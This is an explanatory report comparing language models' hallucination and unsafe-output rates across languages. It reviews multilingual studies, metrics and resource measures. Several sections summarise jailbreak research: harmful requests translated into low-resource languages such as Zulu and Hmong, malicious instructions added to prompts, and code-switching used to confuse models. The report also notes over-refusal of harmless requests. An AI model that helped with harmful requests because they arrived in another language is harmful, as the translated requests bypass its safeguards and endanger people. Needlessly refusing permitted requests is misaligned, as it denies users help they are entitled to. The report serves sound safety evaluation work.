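# How the hallucination and unsafe-output rates of language models vary across languages

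## What counts as a hallucination, an unsafe output and a low-resource language?

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a prompt. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept prompts in dozens of languages. In any of these languages, a model may state something false or help with a request it should have refused, and how often it does either can depend on the language.

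An analyst who has to vouch for a product with users in twenty languages often has a failure rate measured on English prompts. This is because developers built most safety methods and tests for English, as *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) points out. Failure analysis needs an occurrence rate for each type of failure. To compare English with Hindi, the analyst must decide which outputs count as failures, what to divide their number by, and what kind of language Hindi is supposed to represent.

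### Hallucinations and the unit of counting

A hallucination is fluent model output that is false, or that a given source does not support. Answering that the Suez Canal opened in 1896, instead of 1869, is a hallucination against world knowledge. If a user pastes in a company's annual report and the model's summary includes a profit figure that appears nowhere in the report, that figure is a hallucination against a supplied source, even if it happens to be right. Checking the summary requires only the report, while checking the canal's date requires an encyclopedia, preferably one in the language of the answer.

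Researchers count hallucinations in three different units, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. The smallest is the token, the word or fragment of a word in which a model reads and writes. ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated the percentage of tokens that are hallucinated with this formula:

hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N) × 100

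H is the number of tokens that an automatic detector flags as hallucinated, and N is the number of tokens in the answers. P, the detector's precision, is the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated, so multiplying H by P removes the false alarms. R, the detector's recall, is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags, so dividing by R adds back the ones it missed. If a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, the estimate is 800 hallucinated tokens, or 8%.

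Other studies count individual claims. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and compared them with Wikipedia using FActScore, a metric that breaks a text into short factual claims and checks each one. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) uses the coarsest unit, the whole answer, and reports the share of answers with at least one hallucination. That share reached 60% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in Icelandic.

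If a 200-token answer makes 20 claims and one is wrong, with the error taking up four tokens, the hallucination rate is 2% of tokens, 5% of claims and 100% of answers. So the 60% of answers in Thoresen and Smart's worst case doesn't contradict the 7 to 12% of tokens that ul Islam and colleagues found on average for the open models they tested, but the two figures can't be compared either.

The choice of unit can also bias a comparison between languages. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty claims has a 64% chance. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers in languages they know better. A model can therefore look worse in English when errors are counted per answer, merely because its English answers are longer.

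The same content can also take more tokens in one language than in another. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) gives the example of "list index out of range", which takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali because the software that splits text into tokens suits the Latin alphabet better. A per-token rate cancels out this difference only if the false and true parts of an answer split into extra tokens to the same degree.

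### Unsafe outputs, refusals and answers that make no sense

Lemofouet and colleagues define a safe model as one that avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content while remaining useful to its users. The unsafe-output rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, for instance when it refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program on a laptop because the question contains the word "kill". Both rates are needed because a model that declined every request would have an unsafe-output rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

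In English, these two rates cover most outcomes. In other languages, a model may also misunderstand the request, reply about something else, or produce gibberish. These responses are harmless, but they are neither refusals nor helpful answers.

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) put harmful requests to commercial models, all since superseded, in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. ("Jailbreaking" means getting a model to give an answer that its developers trained it to withhold.) They sorted the responses by hand into harmful, harmless and unrelated. In tests with a single message, the language of the prompt had a clear statistical association with the category of the response (χ² = 61.75, p < 0.001). When they merged the harmless and unrelated categories, the association was no longer significant (χ² = 8.07, p =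 0.089). Language had a more visible effect on whether responses made sense than on whether they were harmful. However, the test used only 47 prompts, so it is weak evidence that language made no difference to harm.

Leaving out the unrelated category can hide differences between languages. Suppose 100 harmful requests in English draw 10 harmful answers, 88 harmless ones (mostly refusals) and 2 unrelated ones, while the same requests in isiZulu draw 10 harmful answers, 60 harmless ones and 30 unrelated ones. The unsafe-output rate is 10% in both languages, but among the answers that addressed the request, 10.2% were harmful in English and 14.3% in isiZulu. The model's poor isiZulu prevented some harmful answers, so an update that improved its isiZulu could make it more dangerous. Marx and Dunaiski suspected a similar effect in their longer conversations, where isiXhosa and isiZulu had lower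 rates of harmful answers than English and higher rates of gibberish.

A gibberish reply to a harmless question leaves the user without an answer, but it is neither a hallucination, because it isn't fluent, nor an over-refusal. It is therefore missing from every rate unless researchers count it separately.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for a model to train on. Researchers use different cutoffs for "little" and count different things.

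The usual measure of a language's resources is its share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. Common Crawl automatically detects the main language of each HTML page. The detector knows 160 languages, so it misses or mislabels pages in any other language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports that English had 41.06% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, and adds that the count probably misses some text in non-Latin scripts. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) gives Hindi 0.1967%. Marx and Dunaiski put Kiswahili (Swahili) at 0.0095% and isiZulu at 0.0011%. These figures come from different crawls, so the ratios are rough, but there are about 200 English pages for every Hindi page and 37,000 for every isiZulu page.

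*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses common cut-offs, under which a language is high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is 0.1 to 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. This makes Hindi medium-resource, and Kiswahili and isiZulu low-resource. Bengali is also medium-resource, but only just, with a share of 0.1075% in the figures of Vaidya and colleagues. It counts as low-resource in MultiJail, a widely used set of harmful test prompts.

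Another measure is the number of Wikipedia articles, which can rank languages quite differently. In December 2026 the Hindi Wikipedia had about 173,000 articles and the Kiswahili one about 140,000, although Hindi's share of Common Crawl is some twenty times Kiswahili's. Vaidya and colleagues found more Wikipedia articles in Urdu than in Hindi, while Urdu had less than a sixth of Hindi's share of Common Crawl. A thesis, *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), argues that the size of a Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists in a language, and that Common Crawl is preferable.

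Many studies instead use the six classes defined in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts languages by their number of Wikipedia pages, a proxy for raw text, and their number of datasets in two large catalogues, a proxy for text labelled for research. Class 0 held 2,191 languages, spoken by about a billion people, with virtually no text of either kind. Class 5 held seven languages, including English, with 2.5 billion speakers. The counts date from 2020, but researchers still use the classes. *MLAIRE* (2026), a test of multilingual search, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource.

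The table sets the yardsticks side by side.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Level by that share | Wikipedia articles, December 2026 | Joshi class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | high | 7,274,000 | 5 |
| Hindi | 0.1967% | medium | 173,000 | 4 or 5 |
| Basque | 0.049% | low | 512,000 | 4 or 5 |
| Afrikaans | 0.0095% | low | 148,000 | 3 |
| Kiswahili | 0.0095% | low | 140,000 | 2 |
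| isiZulu | 0.0011% | low | 13,000 | 2 |

*MLAIRE* lists Basque as high-resource alongside English, even though Basque has only about 750,000 speakers and falls well under the 0.1% threshold. Translation researchers use another scale. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) counts documents paired with a translation, and calls a language high-resource if it has more than 50 million such pairs and low-resource if it has between 40,000 and 1 million.

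None of these measures tracks the number of speakers. Tagalog has around 80 million speakers and makes up 0.010% of Common Crawl, while Icelandic has 370,000 speakers and makes up 0.038%. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low share to the Philippine internet being largely in English. Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content, according to figures Roy and Roy collected. Arabic speakers make up 4.1% of the world's population, but only 0.7% of Common Crawl pages are in Arabic, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). A product can therefore have many users in a language even if its model was trained on very little text in that language.

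How well-resourced a language is also depends on how much work developers put into it, not only on how much text is available. Burkert and colleagues place Korean and Arabic in their top tier because the leading AI companies put dedicated work into them. Czech and Indonesian rank lower, although they have more web pages. A claim that models fail more often in "low-resource languages" means little without the list of languages it covers.

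### Translated, localised and mixed prompts

Two studies of the same language can differ in where their prompts came from. For example, one Hindi test might translate the English question "What should I cook for Thanksgiving?", while another might use questions originally written in Hindi.

- A translated prompt keeps the content and changes the language: "Thanksgiving par mujhe kya pakana chahiye?" The Hindi is fine, but few people in India would ever ask this.
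- A localised prompt suits the place and culture, whether someone adapts an existing prompt or writes a new one: "Diwali par mehmanon ke liye kya pakaun?" (What should I cook for guests at Diwali?)
- A code-switched prompt uses two or more languages within one message or sentence: "Diwali dinner ke liye kya cook karun?"

Lemofouet and colleagues note that people in much of Africa code-switch in ordinary conversation. Some researchers have also tested code-switching as a way to confuse models.

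Translated prompts are popular because they can be parallel, meaning that the same prompts exist in several languages and each answer in Hindi can be compared with an English counterpart. How closely the prompts match depends on the quality of the translation. Marx and Dunaiski translated their prompts back into English, scored the results against the originals, and kept only 47 of the 314. Localised prompts usually lack this pairing, since the Diwali question has no exact English equivalent.

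ul Islam and colleagues put 51,133 questions in 30 languages to 11 models, which produced far more answers than people could check by hand. Most large studies use a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that labels another model's outputs as true or false, or as safe or unsafe. (A guard model does a similar job inside a finished product, where it screens prompts or answers.) A judge's sensitivity, called recall in the formula above, is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. Its specificity is the share of sound answers that it labels as sound. Both can vary by language, and Burkert and colleagues warn that judges are least reliable in low-resource languages.

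## Do models make more factual errors in languages other than English?

Models usually make more factual errors in other languages than in English. In studies that included English, models mostly hallucinated less in English, with gaps ranging from a few percentage points to a more than tenfold difference in the hallucination rate. The largest study of the question, by ul Islam and colleagues, found no tendency for models to hallucinate more in languages with less training text, but the 30 languages it covered did not include English.

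### Thirty languages and no link to resources

To imitate people asking a chatbot for information, Ul Islam and colleagues picked random articles from each language's Wikipedia, excluding short or little-edited ones, and had GPT-4 write up to two questions about each article in the article's language. This produced the 51,133 questions from 25,685 articles. The researchers checked a sample in five languages by hand and found that the article contained the answer to 98% of the sampled questions.

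They put the questions to 11 open models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and had roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters (the values set in training, usually counted to measure a model's size). The models did not see the articles, so they had to answer from memory.

The automatic detector then compared each answer with its article. To train it, the researchers machine-translated about 30,000 English examples with marked errors into all the languages. They tested it on passages in which GPT-4 had inserted errors, and used the detector's precision and recall in each language to correct its hallucination counts. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, they also paid people to mark the errors. Hallucination rates corrected with the human labels correlated strongly with those corrected with GPT-4's labels (r = 0.83).

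The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7 to 12% of tokens, with the two Gemma models lowest and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 highest. Sindhi had the lowest rate of any language, at 5.83%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. A language's hallucination rate did not correlate with its share of Common Crawl, the size of its Wikipedia, or the length of the answers (r = −0.05 for length).

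Model size mattered more. Models with up to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more than those with 7 to 9 billion (p = 0.01). However, the two sizes of EuroLLM did not differ significantly, and the larger Gemma did slightly worse than the smaller one.

Models that officially support more languages also hallucinated more (r = 0.88, p = 0.049). EuroLLM supports 35 languages, while Gemma's developer declares support only for English. The gap between small and large models widened as the number of supported languages grew, as expected if small models lack the capacity to handle many languages. But the correlation and p-value are what five data points would give, and model families also differ in many other ways. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing an English-only model for a Hindi product.

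The choice of languages limits what can be concluded from the lack of correlation. English is missing from one end of the scale. At the other end, ul Islam and colleagues had to leave out languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, because even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data. Small models would probably struggle most in these languages.

The estimates for the two extremes, Hebrew and Sindhi, also depend heavily on the detector. It caught only 33% of the planted errors in Hebrew, compared with 69% in Sindhi, so the correction multiplied the Hebrew count by about 2.5. Without the correction, the rates would be roughly 7% for Hebrew and 5% for Sindhi.

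### More errors in Icelandic, Tamil and Swahili

Thoresen and Smart found a large gap in error rates between languages using a different kind of test. They gave each model a Wikipedia article and a question whose answer appeared word for word in the article, then checked the reply only against that article. The test had 1,000 questions in each of four languages. The detectors used to check the replies were trained on answers deliberately falsified using GPT-5-mini.

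Thoresen and Smart reported the hallucination rate both per token and per answer:

| Model | English, % of tokens | Icelandic, % of tokens | English, % of answers | Icelandic, % of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 36 | 7 | 60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2 | 20 | 3 | 27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 17 | 2 | 26 |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 2 | 15 | 3 | 19 |

All five models did best in English, then German, then Danish, and worst in Icelandic, whichever way one counts.

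Some of the Icelandic errors may be false alarms. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detectors may flag too much in lower-resource languages, and that splitting words into more tokens gives a detector more chances to flag something. The Icelandic token rate stays between 15% and 20% for the four larger models, from 12 to 70 billion parameters, and a constant minimum rate of false alarms would produce that pattern. But the detectors did well on answers known to be correct, and false alarms alone can't explain why the smallest model did so much worse than the others in Icelandic.

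In 2024, Chataigner and colleagues found a gap between languages in models' factual recall. They asked six models for biographies of 485 well-known people, all of whom had a Wikipedia page in each of the 19 languages tested. The models were small and large versions of Llama-3, Aya-23 and Qwen2, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In one set-up, the researchers prompted the models in each language, translated the biographies into English and checked every claim against the English Wikipedia.

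Wikipedia supported 71.8% of the claims in English, 69.3% in high-resource languages such as French and Japanese, 61.3% in medium-resource languages such as Hindi and Turkish, and 47.6% in low-resource languages such as Tamil and Swahili. When the researchers wrote the prompt in English and asked for a biography in the low-resource language, the share rose to 56.9%, so part of the gap came from the language of the prompt.

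These percentages somewhat understate the models' accuracy. An unsupported claim can be true but missing from Wikipedia, and the checking model also made mistakes. When Chataigner and colleagues used it to check the English Wikipedia against itself, the score was typically 90 to 100%. Translation may have introduced further errors. The people were also disproportionately American and English-speaking, which probably favoured English. Still, a gap of 24 percentage points is large, and within each model family the bigger model was more accurate.

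### Why the results conflict

The answer may depend on whether a study counts errors per claim or per answer. Suppose a model's English answers contain 15 claims each, and each claim has a 5% chance of being false, while its Swahili answers contain 6 claims each, with a 10% chance. The error rate per claim is twice as high in Swahili, but the average English answer contains more false claims (0.75 versus 0.6).

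| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 15 | 6 |
| False claims, % of claims | 5% | 10% |
| Average false claims per answer | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54% | 1 − 0.90⁶ = 47% |

The model is twice as error-prone in Swahili, claim for claim, but an analyst who counts answers will conclude that it is worse in English. (The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster in a few bad answers, fewer answers contain an error in both languages.)

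The biographies showed a similar pattern. The English ones averaged 82 claims, about 23 of them unsupported, while those in low-resource languages averaged 34, about 18 of them unsupported. The English biographies therefore had more unsupported claims, but also more than three times as many supported ones.

This can't explain why ul Islam and colleagues' results differ from Thoresen and Smart's, though. Both reported a rate per token, and that rate was still far worse in Icelandic than in English. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since the Icelandic gap appeared both in a model smaller than any ul Islam and colleagues tested and in one almost eight times larger than their largest.

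A better explanation is that the two studies share only one language, German, and use different tasks. Thoresen and Smart's trend rests on four languages, all Germanic, and could easily disappear in a larger and more varied set. A model given the article needs only to read Icelandic and copy out the answer, so its errors come from poor command of the language. A model that answers from memory also needs to know the fact, so it can be wrong even when its Hebrew is fluent.

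The choice of questions may matter most. Ul Islam and colleagues drew them from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi and Hebrew questions covered different topics. In a small Wikipedia, the articles long enough to qualify might mostly be about famous subjects, such as the Moon or Mahatma Gandhi. A large Wikipedia also has long articles about minor politicians and suburban railway stations. If so, the Sindhi test was easier, and a model could know less in Sindhi than in Hebrew and still make fewer errors. Nobody has checked whether this happened. But the biographies study avoided the problem by covering the same people in every language, and it found a gap.

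*FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on questions about 2,000 facts sorted into three tiers of languages. Of the questions it didn't refuse, the model got 22.4% wrong in the first tier, 35.7% in the second and 44.1% in the third. The researchers built the questions from English labels, as in "When was Albert Einstein born?", so the rise probably has more to do with which facts they asked about than with the language of the prompt.

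Questions drawn from each language's own sources are closer to what its speakers might ask, but a model's error rate on them reflects both its command of the language and the difficulty of the subject. When models are asked the same questions in every language, they do worse in low-resource languages. The 30-language study shows that this gap may not appear when the questions also differ between languages.

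### Exam questions and short facts in newer models

The gap is much smaller in the strongest current models, at least on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, an undated page in the company's documentation, gives results on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
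|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Fable is the most capable of the four models and Haiku the least. Fable's Swahili score is within 1% of its English score, although Swahili is one of the languages in which the 2024 models wrote unreliable biographies.

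Relative scores can make a gap in errors look smaller than it is. If Fable and Haiku both answered 90% of the English questions correctly, Fable would get 88.7% right in Yoruba, and its error rate would rise from 10% to 11.3%. Haiku would get 78.3% right, and its error rate would more than double, to 21.7%.

The multiple-choice format also makes the exam easier, because the correct answer is always listed and the model doesn't have to write a paragraph of Yoruba in which it might invent something. Anthropic also set the models' reasoning to maximum effort, which would be too slow or expensive for many products.

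Results from short-answer tests are harder to compare with English results because many of these tests exist in only one language. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) tests models on short facts about Korean culture. The models did poorly, and their ranking differed considerably from their ranking on English-centred tests. The best model in English may therefore not be the best choice for Korea. Models that reason before answering showed some promise of narrowing the gap.

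*HalluScore* (2026) tests models on Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. OpenAI's o3 and two models built for Arabic, Noon and Jais, had factual hallucination rates above 80%. Allam, another Arabic model, had a rate of 68.68%, although it had performed about as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on an earlier Arabic test. Because the questions are deliberately difficult and have no English counterparts, these rates can't show that models make more errors in Arabic than in English, but they do show that a model specialised in a language can still be unreliable in it.

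*HalluScore* also found that differences in answer length between models affected their results. Claude Opus, whose answers averaged about 25 words, had a low rate of factual hallucination, but more of its answers were partly wrong than those of GPT-5, which averaged 8 words per answer.

### Election questions in English and Spanish

The best evidence on live products comes from the United States. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested the default consumer models of six companies in June 2026, with web search switched on. The study was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. The researchers wrote 15 practical questions for each of ten states, such as whether a voter can vote by mail, and asked each model every question in English and in Spanish, which gave 900 answers in each language. After a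 first pass by a language model, seven analysts graded the answers against reference answers that the researchers had compiled from official sources.

In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. About 64% of the difference came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Such omissions can keep someone from voting, but they aren't hallucinations. Outdated or false information appeared in 12% of English answers and 18% of Spanish answers, so the per-answer hallucination rate differed by 6 percentage points rather than 16.

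If all the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval for that gap would run from about 3 to 9 points. This is only a rough guide, because all six models answered the same 150 questions, and each answered them only once per language.

The drop from English to Spanish varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. A model's English score was a poor predictor of the size of its drop. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-highest score in English, 84%, but fell more than 20 percentage points in Spanish, while xAI's Grok 4.3 fell only 10 points, from 66%.

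A shortage of text can't explain much of the problem in Spanish, which makes up more than 4% of Common Crawl. Answer length can't explain it either, since de la Fuente and colleagues found that the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer. Literal translation caused some of the errors, such as confusing polling places with county election offices. A lack of web searching may also have contributed. Only a third of the answers that cited no sources were complete, probably because the model hadn't searched the web, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were complete.

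The gap also varied with the type of question. De la Fuente and colleagues asked 50 leading questions about disputed election claims, such as tampering with voter rolls. The models refuted the claims in 91% of their English answers and 89% of their Spanish ones. They endorsed a false claim in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, too few to establish a difference. Journalists and fact-checkers had covered many of these claims at length, whereas the answers to the practical questions depended on state rules that had often changed recently.

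The researchers picked these ten states partly because of those changing rules, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They tested five of the six models through developer interfaces rather than consumer apps, which may have additional safeguards. Neither choice obviously favours English over Spanish.

### News and health questions

A much broader test found problems in every language, but it wasn't designed to rank languages, so it doesn't show whether the problems were equally common in each. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries rate more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in 14 languages. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, including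 hallucinated or outdated details, and almost half had at least one significant problem of some kind. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

Medical researchers have made direct comparisons, usually with small sets of questions. Their results from 2026 are mixed:

- In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, almost all the chatbots scored higher in English than in German, although German is a high-resource language.
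- *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources* found that chatbots answered questions about dental emergencies slightly more accurately in English than in Arabic or Chinese. The difference was small but statistically significant.
- *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* found no significant difference in accuracy between English and Chinese for DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT-4o or Gemini.
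- *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* found no significant difference between English and Arabic in advice for people with diabetes.

The Ramadan study shows why a finding of "no significant difference" needs careful interpretation. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini together gave 138 answers in English and 138 in Arabic. The share that fully followed medical guidelines was nearly the same, 76.8% in English and 77.5% in Arabic. But 11 English answers (8.0%) and 19 Arabic answers (13.8%) contained harmful advice or contradicted the guidelines.

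Assuming the answers are independent, a 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1.5 points in favour of Arabic to 13 points in favour of English. So the study is compatible with no gap, and also with Arabic speakers getting dangerous advice more than twice as often as English speakers. The direction of the gap also varied by chatbot. ChatGPT gave more harmful or contradictory answers in English (15.2%) than in Arabic (10.9%).

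### What small open models can tell us about current products

The 30-language study's hallucination rate of 7 to 12% of tokens shouldn't go into the risk assessment of a current commercial chatbot, such as one built on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The study tested far smaller models that are several generations old, and they answered without searching the web.

Tests of small models probably overstate the gap between languages as well. In Thoresen and Smart's test, the gap between Icelandic and English was 53 percentage points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. In Anthropic's exam results, the shortfall in Yoruba is 13% for Haiku and 1.5% for Fable.

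This doesn't mean there is no gap, however. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the Spanish exam is 99% of its English score, but its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, gave accurate and complete answers to questions about voting 14 percentage points less often in Spanish than in English. These results come from different tasks as well as different models. A live product has to find the current rule, recognize outdated pages and explain the exceptions in the user's language. Exams and questions answered from memory test little of this.

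The small-model studies are more useful to developers who deploy small models, for example on phones or on a company's own servers. A large gap between English and Icelandic in a 12-billion-parameter model gives them good reason to test their own model in Icelandic before releasing it to Icelandic speakers.

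## Do models give more unsafe answers in languages other than English?

Many models give more unsafe answers in other languages than in English, but the size of the gap depends mainly on the model. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of harmful requests in English and 53% of the same requests in Zulu. For requests sent once, with nothing added to get around the safeguards, the gap has since shrunk to a few percentage points or less in the safest commercial models. Small open models still often answer requests in Bengali or Swahili that they refuse in English, and a few models are less safe in English than in most other languages.

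### What the 2023 percentages counted

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) is often quoted for its finding that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. The researchers used Google Translate to put the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, into 12 languages, and added no other malicious instructions. They then sorted GPT-4's answers by hand into harmful, refused and unclear. The 79% includes every request that drew a harmful answer in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Each request therefore had four chances to draw a harmful answer, compared with one in English, where the rate was 0.96%.

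Counted separately by language, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 53% of requests in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani, an average of 35%. The rate was lower in Hmong because two-thirds of the answers were unclear, not because the safeguards worked better. Often GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request. It refused just 24 of the 520 requests in Hmong, compared with 515 in English.

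*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English into nine languages. Its headline finding is that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. However, "high-resource" here means Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The gap with English was much larger:

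| Plain MultiJail requests, 2023 | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

These rates count each language separately. Deng and colleagues also repeated the test with a malicious instruction added to every request. ChatGPT's unsafe-output rate rose to 72% in English and an average of 81% in the other nine languages. GPT-4's rose to 28% in English and an average of 41% in the others. The ratio between English and the other languages shrank, but GPT-4's gap grew from 5 to 12 percentage points.

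The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures of 79% and 10%. Both tested the same version of GPT-4, and their rates are close in several of the languages they share: 1.0% in both for English, 3.7% and 3.5% for Arabic, and 13.3% and 12.7% for Bengali. The rates for Thai were further apart, at 10.4% and 5.1%. Most of the difference between the headline figures comes from how the studies counted unsafe answers and which languages they chose, since Zulu and Hmong have far less text online than Bengali.

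*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduces XSafety, a safety benchmark with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. Professional translators corrected machine translations of the prompts. The prompts in each language fall into 14 categories of 200. Seven categories cover common harms such as insults and crime, six use instructions meant to make the model answer unsafely, and one consists of multiple-choice questions about physical safety. An overall rate of unsafe answers on XSafety therefore combines results from plain and manipulated prompts.

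All four models in the study were safest in English. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 1.0% in English, 15.9% on average in the other languages and 37.4% in Bengali. Even in Japanese, a high-resource language, it was 21.0%. But ChatGPT did worst in the multiple-choice category, where a wrong answer counts as unsafe. Some of the gap therefore comes from ChatGPT understanding the questions less well in other languages, rather than from it helping more often with something harmful.

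Here is what the main figures from 2023 count:

| Rate | Same model in English | What the rate counts | Malicious instruction added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% (GPT-4) | 1% | Requests with a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages | No |
| 53% (GPT-4) | 1% | Harmful answers in Zulu | No |
| 10% (GPT-4) | 1% | Harmful answers, average of three low-resource languages | No |
| 41% (GPT-4) | 28% | Harmful answers, average of nine languages | Yes |
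| 16% (ChatGPT) | 1% | Unsafe answers, average of nine languages | In six of 14 categories |

### Plain requests to newer commercial models

Marx and Dunaiski sent their 47 MultiJail requests to seven models from five companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful answers in English, although the effect of language was not significant.

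Marx and Dunaiski compare their results with an 83% unsafe-answer rate for Kiswahili in 2023 and conclude that safeguards have improved. But the 83% comes from MultiJail's tests with a malicious instruction, which Marx and Dunaiski's single-message test did not include. For plain requests in Kiswahili, ChatGPT's 2023 rate was 7.9%, lower than DeepSeek's 13.0%, so the comparison doesn't show any progress in Kiswahili.

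The evidence for progress in isiZulu is better. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the plain isiZulu requests in Yong and colleagues' test, while GPT-4o did so for fewer than 10% in Marx and Dunaiski's test. Both teams used Google Translate and labelled the answers by hand, but they used different requests.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reports a larger test that allows a closer comparison with 2023. It put AdvBench's 520 requests to GPT-4o in ten languages. The unsafe-output rate was 0.2% in English and Arabic and 0.8% in Bengali, compared with 13.3% in Bengali for GPT-4 two years earlier. The improvement is probably real but may be slightly overstated, because GPT-4o judged its own answers and developers may have trained their models on requests similar to AdvBench's, which have been public since 2023.

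Atil and colleagues also used 200 plain requests from HarmBench, a broader test that covers illegal activities, hacking, misinformation, weapons and harassment. The table shows unsafe-output rates in six of the ten languages:

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
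| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | 4.0% | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 8.5% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 16.0% | 15.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |

The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, gave harmful answers at most 8% of the time in every language. Sonnet 4's rate in English tied with Swahili for the highest of the ten languages. But the counts were small, with 12 harmful answers in English and 3 in Bengali, and its English rate on AdvBench was unremarkable. This is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 is generally less safe in English.

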